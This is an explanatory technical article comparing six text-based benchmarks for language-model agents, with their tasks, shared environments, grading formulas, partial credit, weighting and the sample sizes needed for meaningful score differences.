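# Text-based benchmarks for language-model agents: feedback, released trajectories, baselines and interface realism

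## What an agent benchmark consists of, and the six compared here

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act in several steps. At each step, the model writes an action, such as a search or a click, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An agent benchmark consists of a fixed set of tasks, an environment to attempt them in, and a rule for scoring the attempts. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress.

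Early tests of language models mostly consisted of one prompt, one response and one check. Agent benchmarks have more parts, and their builders make different choices about each. These choices vary widely across six text-based benchmarks from 2022 to 2024 (WebShop, WebArena, AgentBench, TravelPlanner, AgentBoard and AgentGym). Scores from two of these benchmarks often can't be compared directly, even when both are called "success rate".

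### One run, from request to grade

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop in which an agent has to buy a product that fits a written request. *ReAct* (2022) includes a complete WebShop run, in which the request is for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips at under 50 dollars. That paper introduced a prompting method, also called ReAct, in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions.

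The agent starts with a search that repeats most of the request. The shop returns a plain-text results page showing the first few of 50 products. The first is a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps for $85, followed by a variety pack of fruit snacks and a six-pack of banana crisps from a brand called Nature's Turn. The agent reasons in text that none of the three is an exact match but the banana crisps are worth a look, and opens that product. Its page lists eleven flavours, three pack sizes and a price of $12.99. The agent clicks "apple cinnamon", then the pack of 16, then "Buy Now". The run scores 1.0, the maximum.

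In this run, the agent decides in its reasoning to buy the pack of six but then clicks the pack of sixteen. WebShop scores only the purchase, so the slip did not lower the score.

A second agent, which acts without writing any reasoning, got the same request and made the same search. It opened the $85 strawberry banana crisps and bought them immediately, without choosing a flavour. The run scored 0.125 rather than zero because WebShop gives partial credit.

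These two runs illustrate nearly all the terms the comparison needs. The written request is the instruction, and the shop is the environment. Each page of text returned after an action is an observation. One attempt at one task is an episode, or run, and the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions is a trajectory. The grader is the program, or in some benchmarks a second model, that scores a finished run. The success rate is the share of tasks that the grader counts as fully solved, so the 0.125 run adds a little to WebShop's average score but nothing to its success rate.

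Terms vary. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a run a "trial" and a trajectory a "transcript". It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

The software around the model is called the harness. It assembles the text that the model reads at each step, which includes more than the shop's page. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), which still uses WebShop as an environment, the prompt contains the task, the number of steps so far, a limited number of recent observations and actions, the current page, the list of actions that the page allows, and two candidate actions from which the model must pick the better one. The researchers chose this arrangement, and another team could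 run the same shop with a different one.

*AGENTBENCH* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways a run can end into five types: the run ends normally, the history exceeds the model's context limit, the output breaks the required format, the output has the right format but names an impossible action, or the agent uses up its turns or starts repeating itself. The rule for when to stop a run is another design choice that can change a score.

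### The same loop in symbols

Most of the six papers describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process the world is in some state, an action moves it to a next state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees some of the state and has to work out or go looking for the rest. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTGYM*, give the fullest notation, with six components:

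(U, S, A, O, T, r)

- U is the set of instructions. One of them, u, starts each run.
- S is the set of states. In WebShop a state is a web page of one of four types: search, results, item, or item detail.
- A is the set of actions. WebShop has two kinds, typing a search and choosing a button, and the agent can search only on the search page.
- O is the set of observations, the text that the agent receives.
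- T is the transition function, S × A → S. It gives the next state for each state and action. In WebShop it is deterministic: the same click on the same page always leads to the same place, and the same query always gets the same results.
- r is the reward, a number for how well the agent did. WebShop's runs from 0 to 1 and arrives only with the purchase.

WebShop is partially observable in two ways. The agent has to open a product to read its options, and it never sees the product's attributes, such as "waterproof", which the reward formula uses. It has to infer these attributes from the title and description.

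The agent itself is a policy, π, which assigns probabilities to what comes next given everything so far. With ReAct prompting, each step has two parts, a thought h and an action a:

hₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | u, h₁, a₁, o₁, …, hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | u, h₁, a₁, o₁, …, hₜ, aₜ, oₜ, hₜ₊₁)

The sign "~" means "drawn from". The environment is deterministic here, but the model samples its actions, so two runs of one agent on the same task can differ, and a single run per task gives a noisy score. A trajectory of n steps is the sequence τ = (h₁, a₁, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, hₙ, aₙ), and the grader computes the final reward r(u, τ).

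The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which is why length matters so much. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and can't repair a mistake. It would finish a five-step task about 77% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36% of the time. Xi and colleagues' trajectories average 5.1 rounds in WebShop and 19.9 in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, so this range is a realistic one. (Real agents do sometimes recover, so the figures only illustrate the effect.)

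The other benchmarks fit the same frame with some adjustments. *WEBARENA* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the instruction outside the tuple and defines the reward over the entire sequence of actions and states. Its grader can therefore check whether an order exists, whereas WebShop's reward depends on the last page and the final click. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces U with a goal g and adds a feedback function, oₜ = f(sₜ, aₜ). The function returns a description of the new state after a valid action, an error message after an impossible one, and a list of valid actions if the agent requests it.

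TravelPlanner is the hardest of the six to fit to this notation. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its environment as partially observable, but in words rather than symbols. In symbols, U would be the travel requests, A the calls to six search tools and a notebook, O the records that come back, and r a check of the finished itinerary against a list of constraints. The benchmark also has a "sole-planning" mode, in which the researchers give the agent all the necessary information at the start. With plain prompting, the loop then has only one step and nothing is hidden from the agent. Scores from this mode measure planning from given facts, and the paper reports them separately from scores in the mode where the agent has to find the facts first.

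### Who built the six, and what for

Yao and colleagues at Princeton built WebShop in 2022 to train agents with automatic scoring, so that no person had to judge each attempt. They scraped 1.18 million products from Amazon, collected 12,087 requests from crowd workers, and trained models first to copy human shoppers and then to improve by trial and error.

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon released WebArena in 2023. They thought existing environments, including WebShop, oversimplified the web, so they built four kinds of working websites (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system) and wrote 812 tasks for them. Anyone can host the sites themselves, so changes to the live web don't affect comparisons.

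AgentBench, also from 2023, was built to rank models. Liu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, Ohio State and Berkeley, tested 27 language models in eight environments with the same simple prompting method. They published the answers for the development set but not the test set.

In January 2024, Ma and colleagues released AgentBoard, which covers nine kinds of task. They argued that most models scored near zero on hard tasks, so the success rate did not show real differences between them. AgentBoard therefore adds a progress rate, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent got in a task.

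Researchers at Fudan University, Ohio State, Penn State and Meta released TravelPlanner in February 2024. It tests planning under many constraints at once. An itinerary has to fit the budget and the traveller's wishes, and also obey unstated rules such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. Xie and colleagues wrote 1,225 requests and paid graduate students to produce a valid plan for each, so every request has at least one solution.

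The last of the six, AgentGym, is from June 2024 and supports both training and evaluation. Xi and colleagues at Fudan put 14 environments behind one interface, with 1,160 test tasks, 6,130 recorded trajectories for training, and their own training method. Their paper's comparison with earlier frameworks labels AgentBench and AgentBoard "Eval" and AgentGym "Eval & Train".

What a score means depends on the benchmark's purpose. Yao and colleagues reported WebShop results for models that had trained on WebShop, so their scores measure how well a model can learn to use this shop. When Liu and colleagues put WebShop into AgentBench, they tested general-purpose models on it with only a prompt, so those scores measure how well a model copes with a shop it had no specific training for.

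At least some of the six are still in use, though not always in full. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) evaluated agents on AgentGym but left out several environments that need online access, because the researchers' network didn't permit it. Its result covers only a subset of AgentGym, so it isn't comparable with a full AgentGym score. AgentGym also now has a successor, *AgentGym2* (2026), in which Xi, Yang and colleagues aim at what they call "de-idealized" real-world environments.

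### A published comparison of all six

*Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader et al., August 2024) compares the six in an appendix that surveys popular benchmarks. The paper, from LG Electronics' AI lab in Toronto, mainly tests ways to improve plans on TravelPlanner. The comparison covers only text-based environments. It omits ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and Mind2Web, a web-browsing dataset, because larger benchmarks already contain them. By that rule it should also have omitted WebShop, which is in AgentBench, AgentBoard and AgentGym, and WebArena, which is in AgentBoard and AgentGym.

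The comparison by Chen and colleagues reads in full:

| Benchmark | Task | Feedback provided? | Trajectory released? | Baseline | Realistic interface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Web | No | Expert | Rule, IL, RL, IL+RL | Yes |
| WebArena | Web | No | Expert, Agent | Direct, CoT | Yes |
| AgentBench | Web, Code, Game, Embodiment | No | Not found | CoT | Yes |
| TravelPlanner | Tool, Planning | Yes | Expert | Direct, CoT, ReAct, Reflexion | No |
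| AgentBoard | Web, Game, Tool, Embodiment | Partially | Not found | Direct | Partially |
| AgentGym | Web, Code, Game, Tool, Embodiment | Partially | Expert, Agent | BC (SFT), ReAct, AgentEvol | Yes |

"Embodiment" covers tasks in a simulated physical space, such as tidying a kitchen by text command. "Expert" trajectories come from people or another trusted source, and "agent" trajectories from the models under test.

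A baseline is a reference result against which to judge a new agent. In the baseline column, "Rule" is a fixed procedure, which in WebShop means searching for the exact text of the request and buying the first result. IL, imitation learning, trains a model to copy recorded runs, and RL, reinforcement learning, trains it on the rewards from its own attempts. BC (SFT), behavioural cloning by supervised fine-tuning, is much the same as IL. "Direct" means prompting without a special reasoning technique. CoT, chain of thought, has the model reason in text before it answers, and Reflexion has it write a critique of a failed attempt and try again. AgentEvol is Xi and colleagues' own training method, in which an agent alternates between exploring environments and learning from the runs it has collected.

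Chen and colleagues don't define the entries, which makes them hard to rely on. "No" under feedback for WebShop might mean that the shop gives no error messages, which are observations that an action was invalid or failed. It might instead mean that the shop gives no evaluative feedback, which is information during the run about how close the agent is to success or which requirement it is breaking. It can't mean that the shop gives no response, because every click returns a page. "Partially" could refer to either error messages or evaluative feedback. "Not found" could mean that no trajectories exist or that the team didn't come across them. The sections below check the entries against the original papers.

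Each column records something that affects whether a comparison is fair. "Task" matters because an agent may be good at shopping and bad at databases, so averages over different mixes of tasks have no clear relation to each other. "Feedback provided?" matters because an agent that learns mid-run which requirement it has broken can fix the mistake instead of guessing. "Trajectory released?" matters because a model trained on the released runs has an advantage over one that has only read the instructions. "Baseline" matters because a score of 20% means little without knowing what a simple rule, or an agent that does nothing, would score on the same tasks. "Realistic interface?" matters because skill with a tidy list of buttons may not carry over to a real website.

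*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous benchmark. An agent must succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested ("task validity"), and it must receive a positive grade if and only if it succeeds at the task ("outcome validity"). The paper includes a case in which an agent that returns nothing counts as successful on a task that should require it to look up information and interpret ticket rules. Running a null agent, which does nothing or always gives the same answer, is an easy way to catch some violations of these conditions.

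Chen and colleagues' comparison has no column for the grader, on which outcome validity depends, or for the harness, which Anthropic treats as one unit with the model when testing. Leaving out the harness matters even among these six benchmarks. When a run's history grows too long for the model, AgentBench ends the run, while AgentBoard drops the oldest steps and lets the agent continue.

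## Tasks, and how the six benchmarks reuse one another

The "Task" column in Chen and colleagues' comparison is accurate, but it doesn't show how many tasks each score is based on or that several of the benchmarks contain the same tasks.

### What each benchmark asks an agent to do

Every WebShop task is a purchase. Xi and colleagues reprint a request for black men's pants in size large, slim fit with a straight leg and an elastic waist, for less than 50 dollars. The request also specifies "long sleeve", which makes no sense for pants. Any benchmark that draws on Yao and colleagues' 12,087 WebShop requests also inherits odd ones like this.

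WebArena tasks are longer and more varied than WebShop tasks. In one WebArena task that Ma and colleagues use, the agent has to show the issues in the ffmpeg-python code repository that have labels related to questions. It must find the repository on the code-hosting site, open the list of issues and filter it, choosing at each step among 12 kinds of action, compared with two in WebShop. Ma and colleagues count about 25 turns and 15,000 tokens of text for a WebArena task, and about 3 turns and 1,200 tokens for a WebShop task. Zhou and colleagues made the 812 WebArena tasks from 241 templates, so on average three or four tasks share a template and differ only in details.

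Liu and colleagues put eight environments into AgentBench, with 1,091 test tasks between them:

- 144 tasks in a Linux terminal, such as counting the users whose directories are not under /home
- 300 database tasks
- 150 questions about a knowledge graph, a very large store of linked facts
- 50 lateral thinking puzzles, in which the agent works out a strange story by asking a host who may only answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant"
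- 20 matches of a card game between two teams of fish
- 200 WebShop tasks
- 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, such as putting a pan on the dining table
- 177 browsing tasks from Mind2Web.

Each task in the small environments has a large effect on the overall score. To compute that score, Liu and colleagues divide an agent's result in each environment by the average result of the 27 models they tested, then average over the eight environments. One card match is worth 5 points of a win rate that averaged 12.0, while one database task is worth a third of a point of a score that averaged 13.0. Winning one more match therefore raises the overall score about as much as solving 16 more database tasks.

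A TravelPlanner task is a request for an itinerary of 3, 5 or 7 days, covering one, two or three cities. An easy request is for one traveller with a budget. A medium one is for two to eight people and adds a requirement about cuisine, room type or house rules. A hard one has three requirements from a pool that also covers transport. For example, a hard seven-day request might be for five people who want private rooms and Mexican food and won't fly. The request names only a state, so the agent has to choose the three cities. Xie and colleagues count 17 look-ups in the reference plan for a seven-day trip and 7 for a three-day one. They also reset each budget to the cost of the human-written plan, because their first budgets might have been generous enough to make the task easy.

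Three trip lengths and three difficulty levels make nine groups. Each group has 5 training requests and 20 validation requests, for totals of 45 and 180. The other 1,000 of the 1,225 requests form the test set.

Ma and colleagues give AgentBoard's total as 1,013 tasks, though their counts for its nine environments add up to 1,012. One of the nine is Jericho, a collection of text adventure games. In one game, the agent must leave the house and escape the city by car without getting caught, and taking a shower counts as progress. The original games take agents 50 to 300 steps, so Ma and colleagues rewrote the goals so that each needs at most 15 subgoals.

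AgentGym is the broadest of the six, with 89 task types, but 70 of them come from two environments. BabyAI, a small grid world that the agent sees as text, supplies 40 and ScienceWorld 30, while ten of the environments have only one type each. In a typical BabyAI task, the agent has to pick up a green box. Xi and colleagues show an agent that walks forward until its turns run out, even though the box is directly in front of it. Of the 1,160 test tasks, 200 are database questions that the agent answers in a single step, so they hardly test it as an agent.

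### Shared environments

AgentBench, AgentBoard and AgentGym share more than WebShop and WebArena. All three also contain ALFWorld, and AgentGym's text version of BabyAI comes from AgentBoard, as do five environments in which the agent uses software tools. The table gives the number of tasks in each shared environment, counting only the test sets for AgentBench and AgentGym.

| Environment | AgentBench | AgentBoard | AgentGym |
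|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 251 | 200 |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 134 | 200 |
| WebArena | – | 245 | 20 |
| ScienceWorld | – | 90 | 200 |
| BabyAI | – | 112 | 90 |
| Tools (weather, films, academic papers, to-do lists, spreadsheets) | – | 100 | 100 |
| Environments found in only one of the three | 841 | 80 | 350 |
| Total | 1,091 | 1,012 | 1,160 |

About 92% of AgentBoard's tasks, 70% of AgentGym's and 23% of AgentBench's are in environments that at least one of the other two also has. AgentGym's test sets for academic papers and spreadsheets also reuse the 20 questions that Ma and colleagues wrote for each in AgentBoard. TravelPlanner is the only one of the six benchmarks that shares nothing with the others.

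An agent that does well on WebShop can therefore look good on four of the six benchmarks for that reason alone. AgentLM, a set of Llama 2 models, was trained on recorded runs from AgentBench's environments. When Xi and colleagues tested the largest version on AgentGym in 2024, it solved 49.5% of the WebShop tasks, against 15.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, and the two were level on ALFWorld. AgentLM would look like the better agent on these two environments, which AgentBench also includes. But on TextCraft, a crafting game that isn't in AgentBench, it solved 4% of the tasks and GPT-4-Turbo solved 77%.

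The same thing happens with current small models. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, training on AgentGym's recorded runs raised Qwen3-14B's score on WebShop from 9.6 to 88.9 but lowered its score on Wordle, the word-guessing game, from 100 to 32.

Shared environments don't make the overall scores interchangeable. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which AgentBoard scores correlate with scores on reasoning and coding tests, while AgentBench scores correlate with those on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They attribute the difference to AgentBoard's heavier demands on planning. Both benchmarks include WebShop and ALFWorld, but more than three quarters of AgentBench's tasks come from other environments.

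### One name, several tests

At least five different tests are now called WebShop. AgentBench has 200 WebShop tasks. AgentBoard has 251, and Ma and colleagues rewrote some of the shop's error messages. Xi and colleagues selected 6,910 of the original requests and set aside 200 for testing. *From History to State* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 test requests in a shop cut down to 1,000 products. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 requests from WebShop's 20 largest product categories.

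The size of the shop changes the task, because a vague query is much more likely to bring up the right product in a shop of 1,000 products than in the full shop of 1.18 million. A search returns at most 50 products, which is 5% of the small shop and about 0.004% of the full one.

The choice of categories also matters. Zhang and colleagues used only large categories because a sample from the whole dataset would have left many categories with few tasks or none. That is sensible, but they were testing agents that store lessons from earlier tasks and look them up by task type. With 100 training tasks spread over the same 20 categories, an agent has on average five earlier tasks to learn from in each. It would have fewer per category if the requests came from the whole shop.

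*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* includes an unusually direct comparison, because its researchers ran the same models on AgentBench's WebShop and on AgentGym's. GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 on AgentBench's version and 21.9 on AgentGym's. The order of the models reversed too:

| Model | AgentBench's WebShop | AgentGym's WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 15.1 |
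| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 21.9 |

The models are the same, so the difference must come from the choice of tasks, the prompts, the step limits or the scoring. A success rate over 200 tasks can only be a multiple of 0.5%, so 36.2 and 21.9 must be averages of WebShop's partial credit, which the two versions may award differently.

ALFWorld test sets vary just as much. Xie, Wang and colleagues use 140 games set in rooms that also appear in the training data ("seen") and 134 in new rooms ("unseen"), as do Zhang and colleagues. AgentBench's test set has 50 games, but *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* reports scores for it such as 45% and 55%, which are impossible with 50 games. All the paper's scores for this set are multiples of five, which fits AgentBench's development set of 20 games.

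Xi and colleagues kept 20 of WebArena's 812 tasks in AgentGym. Their main results cover only 11 of AgentGym's 14 environments and leave out WebArena, so they don't measure how well an agent does on it, even though AgentGym includes the WebArena software.

TravelPlanner has not been divided in this way, but its two modes have the same effect. In 2024 GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of the test requests when it had to look up the information itself, and for 4.4% when Xie and colleagues supplied it. That model is long out of date, but the sevenfold gap came from the set-up, so a TravelPlanner score is still ambiguous unless the mode is stated.

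### What the 2026 papers use them for

The 2026 papers by Xie, Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues use these environments mainly to develop training methods, and neither tests a flagship model.

Xie, Wang and colleagues want small models that can run on a person's own device, so that private emails and documents don't have to go to an outside company. They treat WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld as stand-ins for chores that people repeat. They train open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, first on successful recorded runs and then by trial and error. Training changes only a small add-on to each model, about 2% of the parameters, and one graphics processor is enough for the main runs. A program written for each environment also helps the agent keep track of its progress. In WebShop, it lists the product options already chosen and those still to choose. The method works well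 in a 1,000-product shop, where an 8-billion-parameter model reached a 76.8% success rate. The same model solved 23.6% with the tracker and no training, so the higher score reflects the whole method rather than how well the underlying model shops.

Zhang and colleagues' agents, built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash, write down lessons from earlier attempts and retrieve them later, while the model's parameters stay fixed. This is still training in the ordinary sense, because an agent can make 8,000 attempts in an environment before its test (100 training tasks, eight attempts at each, and ten passes through the set).

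*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* renames the actions in AgentBench and AgentGym to test whether trained agents have learned the tasks or only the wording of the commands. It trains open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and compares them with other models, including GPT-5-mini.

The old environments are convenient for research on training methods because the runs are short, the grading is automatic and a small model has plenty of room to improve. A score from such a paper is good evidence of how training methods compare in the same set-up, but weak evidence of which model is the stronger agent in general.

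### How many tasks a score needs

A benchmark score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a success rate p on n independent tasks it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20 tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is √(0.25 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so an agent that solves 10 of 20 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate from about 28% to 72%. The last column below gives the smallest gap between two agents' scores near 50% that chance would not normally produce, if each agent attempts its own sample of tasks.

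| Tasks | Example | Value of one task (points) | Standard error at 50% (points) | Gap needed between two agents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | AgentGym's WebArena | 5 | 11.2 | 31 |
| 100 | Zhang and colleagues' WebShop | 1 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 200 | AgentBench's and AgentGym's WebShop | 0.5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 500 | Xie, Wang and colleagues' WebShop | 0.2 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 812 | Full WebArena | 0.12 | 1.8 | 5 |

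A benchmark needs four times as many tasks to halve the standard error. Small sets are also more likely to miss a weak agent's abilities. An agent that can solve 10% of WebArena tasks would score zero on 20 randomly chosen ones about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

The formula is only a rough guide. When two agents attempt the same tasks, part of the noise cancels because a hard task tends to be hard for both, so a smaller gap can be meaningful. But the formula understates the noise on WebArena, where tasks from the same template aren't independent. If an agent either solved or failed all the tasks from a template together, the 812 tasks would provide only as much information as 241 independent ones, and the standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 1.8. The real figure lies somewhere between the two.

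The third reason is that agents vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues report GPT-4's success rate on ALFWorld as 46.3% plus or minus 20.3 points. With 134 games, the choice of tasks alone would account for about 8 points either way. They attribute the wide spread among commercial models mainly to extra processing by the providers.

A small spread between repeated runs can also mislead. Xie, Wang and colleagues report their 76.8% on WebShop with a spread of 0.2 points over three runs on the same 500 requests. That spread reflects only the agent's randomness, while the standard error from the choice of requests is about 1.9 points. The best published result in their comparison is 76.9%, which they rightly call a tie because the 0.1-point gap equals half of one request.

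The same arithmetic helps interpret GPT-5-mini's conflicting results. On ALFWorld it scored 60% in AgentBench's version and 45.5% in AgentGym's. If the AgentBench score comes from 20 games, the standard error of the difference is about 11.5 points, so the 14.5-point gap could easily be chance. On WebShop, with 200 tasks in each version, the standard error is at most 4.5 points, so the 14.3-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

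## How a finished run is graded

AgentBench reports WebShop scores as an average reward, not a success rate, so they are hard to interpret without the formula that converts a purchase into a reward. The other benchmarks grade runs in different ways, and several 2026 audits found that automatic graders often grade runs incorrectly.

### Partial credit in WebShop

When an agent clicks "Buy Now" in WebShop, the grader compares the product with the request. Yao and colleagues define the reward as

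r = r_type × (A + O + P) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

- A is the number of requested attributes, such as "waterproof", that the product has.
- O is the number of requested options, such as size or colour, that the agent chose correctly.
- P is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't.
- r_type, the type reward, is a multiplier from 0 to 1 that lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Without it, plant-based meat could earn full marks on a request for butter, since both can be cruelty-free and come in packs of two.

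One request in the paper is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. It contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the bottom of the fraction is 4. If the agent buys a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker for 80 dollars but in red, the reward is

1 × (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

WebShop has two main measures. The task score is the average reward times 100, so buying the red sneakers adds three quarters as much to it as a perfect purchase. The success rate counts only runs with a reward of exactly 1, so this purchase counts as a failure.

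This explains an odd pair of results. The rule baseline, which buys the first search result, has a task score of 45.6 but a success rate of only 9.6%. It never chooses an option, so O is always zero. But the search engine tends to return products that resemble the request. The rule's purchases have 66.6% of the requested attributes, and their average type reward is 80.5%. For the sneaker request, a purchase with these averages and an acceptable price would earn

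0.805 × (1.33 + 0 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.47

which is close to the real average. The rule can earn a full reward only when the request names no options and the first result happens to fit everything else. A task score in the forties could therefore come from an agent that solves almost half the tasks and gets nothing on the rest, or from a program a few lines long that never compares two products.

The two measures can also rank agents differently. When Yao and colleagues trained their imitation model further on the reward, its task score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, while its success rate slipped from 29.1% to 28.7%. That slip is only two purchases in 500 test requests, so the success rate effectively stayed the same. The agent now took about half as many steps and looked at fewer products. Because the reward gives partial credit, the training had taught the agent to make up for choosing the right options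 less often (the option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9) by scoring higher on attributes, type and price.

The grader's list of attributes is another source of error. Yao and colleagues extracted common two-word phrases from the product texts and kept 670 after checking them by hand. Each product has about three. A shoe described as "cushioned" may not have "soft sole" listed, so an agent that sensibly buys it when asked for a soft sole loses credit.

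The published formula for the type reward also seems to contain a misprint. It sets the type reward to 0.5 when the title and both of the product's categories match, so even the exact product requested would earn only half the full reward. This can't be right, because expert human shoppers earned the full reward on 59.6% of requests. Anyone who rebuilds the grader from the paper instead of the released code could end up with a different grader.

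### Answers and website state in WebArena

WebArena gives no partial credit. Zhou and colleagues wrote a check for each of the 812 tasks, and a run either passes it or fails. When the task is to find something out, the check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

- Exact match requires the two to be identical. For the question of which customer has the most cancellations, the answer must be "Samantha Jones".
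- Must-include requires the answer to contain certain text. For a request to find the customer with a given phone number, it must contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com".
- Fuzzy match asks a language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, whether the two mean the same. Zhou and colleagues use it when the wording can vary, as with a walking time of "2h58min" that an agent might write as "2 hours 58 minutes".

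When the task is to reach a page or change something on a site, a program fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's API or a script on the page, then applies the same text comparisons. One task is to post a question asking whether the user needs a car in NYC. The program finds the latest post and checks that its URL contains "/f/nyc", which identifies the forum, and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route to this result, whereas some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence and so penalised valid alternatives.

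Text matching can reject correct output and accept incorrect output. A post that asks "Do I need to rent a car in New York City?" fails the check, and a post that says "Never bring a car in NYC" passes it. An answer that lists every customer in the shop would also pass the check for Sean Miller. Fuzzy matching handles wording better, and Zhou and colleagues found it almost perfectly accurate in their tests, but it makes the grade depend on a particular model, so switching to a newer model changes the grader.

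Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the correct response is to say so. The published success rates imply 36 such tasks. An agent that answered "N/A" to all 812 tasks would score 4.4%. The weakest model in the 2023 paper, Google's text-bison-001, scored 5.05%.

### All constraints at once in TravelPlanner

Xie and colleagues grade a travel plan in two stages. GPT-4-Turbo converts the agent's written plan into a structured list of transport, meals, attractions and places to stay, and a script then checks the list. (A good plan can therefore fail because of a mistake in the conversion.) They report four kinds of result:

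- The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent produces a plan at all, within 30 steps.
- The commonsense pass rate covers eight rules that the request leaves unstated, such as a sensible route between cities and a stay long enough for the accommodation's minimum.
- The hard constraint pass rate covers what the request does state, such as the budget, cuisine or type of room.
- The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy everything.

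The two constraint pass rates come in a micro and a macro version:

micro = constraints met, added up over all plans / constraints that apply, added up over all plans

macro = plans that meet every constraint of that kind / all plans

Suppose an agent attempts four requests, each with eight commonsense rules and three hard constraints.

| Request | Commonsense rules met | Hard constraints met | Passes everything? |
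|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no mistakes | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 2: repeats a restaurant | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 | No |
| 3: goes over budget | 8 of 8 | 2 of 3 | No |
| 4: no plan delivered | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | No |

A TravelPlanner score is ambiguous unless the measure is named. Here, the delivery rate is 75%. The commonsense pass rate is 72% (23 of 32) in the micro version and 50% in the macro version. The hard constraint pass rate is 67% (8 of 12) in the micro version and 50% in the macro version. The final pass rate is 25%.

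The same gap is larger in real results. Xie and colleagues tested greedy search, a simple program that always tries to keep costs down. It delivered a plan for each of the 1,000 test requests and met 72.0% of the commonsense rules, but no plan met all eight. If its mistakes were spread at random, about 7% of the plans would have met all eight (0.72⁸), so it probably breaks particular rules every time.

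GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes in 2024 were closer to random. When it had all the information it needed, it met 80.6% of the commonsense rules, and 15.2% of its plans met all eight, close to the 18% expected if mistakes on each rule were independent. Many of the failures came from the minimum-stay rule, which only about a third of the plans met, whereas no plan visited an attraction twice. Better models will score higher on every measure, but the micro rate will still be much higher than the final pass rate as long as each plan has many chances to fail.

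### AgentBench's overall score

AgentBench combines eight environments that use six different measures. To put them on one scale, Liu and colleagues divide each result by the average of the 27 models they tested in 2023, as the previous section described. GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 comes from these results:

| Environment | Measure | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | GPT-4 ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
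| Linux terminal | Success rate | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Databases | Success rate | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | F1 | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | Win rate | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Share of the story worked out | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| ALFWorld | Success rate | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| WebShop | Average reward | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Mind2Web | Share of steps correct | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |

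F1 measures how well a set of answers matches the correct set, penalizing both missing and extra answers. The last column adds up to 32.06, and dividing by eight gives 4.01.

The overall score counts each environment's average as 1, so a gain of 3.5 points on the lateral thinking puzzles or 30.7 points on WebShop adds 0.125. Those gains are equivalent to solving fewer than two more of the 50 puzzles or making 61 more perfect purchases across the 200 shopping tasks. GPT-4's 16.6 on the puzzles contributes more than twice as much to its overall score as its 61.1 on WebShop.

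Liu and colleagues weight the tasks because models tend to score higher on WebShop, so it would count for too much in a plain average. But their method gives the most weight to whatever the 2023 models did worst on, and eleven of the 27 models scored zero on the puzzles.

The weighting changes at least one ranking. Anthropic's claude-instant has a higher overall score than Google's chat-bison-001, 1.60 to 1.39, but chat-bison-001 leads in a plain average of the eight results, 20.5 to 19.7. The order reverses because of the puzzles, on which claude-instant scored 12.6 and chat-bison-001 scored 4.4. Without the puzzles, chat-bison-001 would lead under Liu and colleagues' method too.

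The puzzles' influence on AgentBench's overall score grows as agents improve, because Liu and colleagues based the permanent weights on the 2023 averages to keep later scores comparable. An agent with a perfect result in every environment would have an overall score of about 10.1, with 35% coming from the 50 puzzles and 4% from the 200 WebShop tasks.

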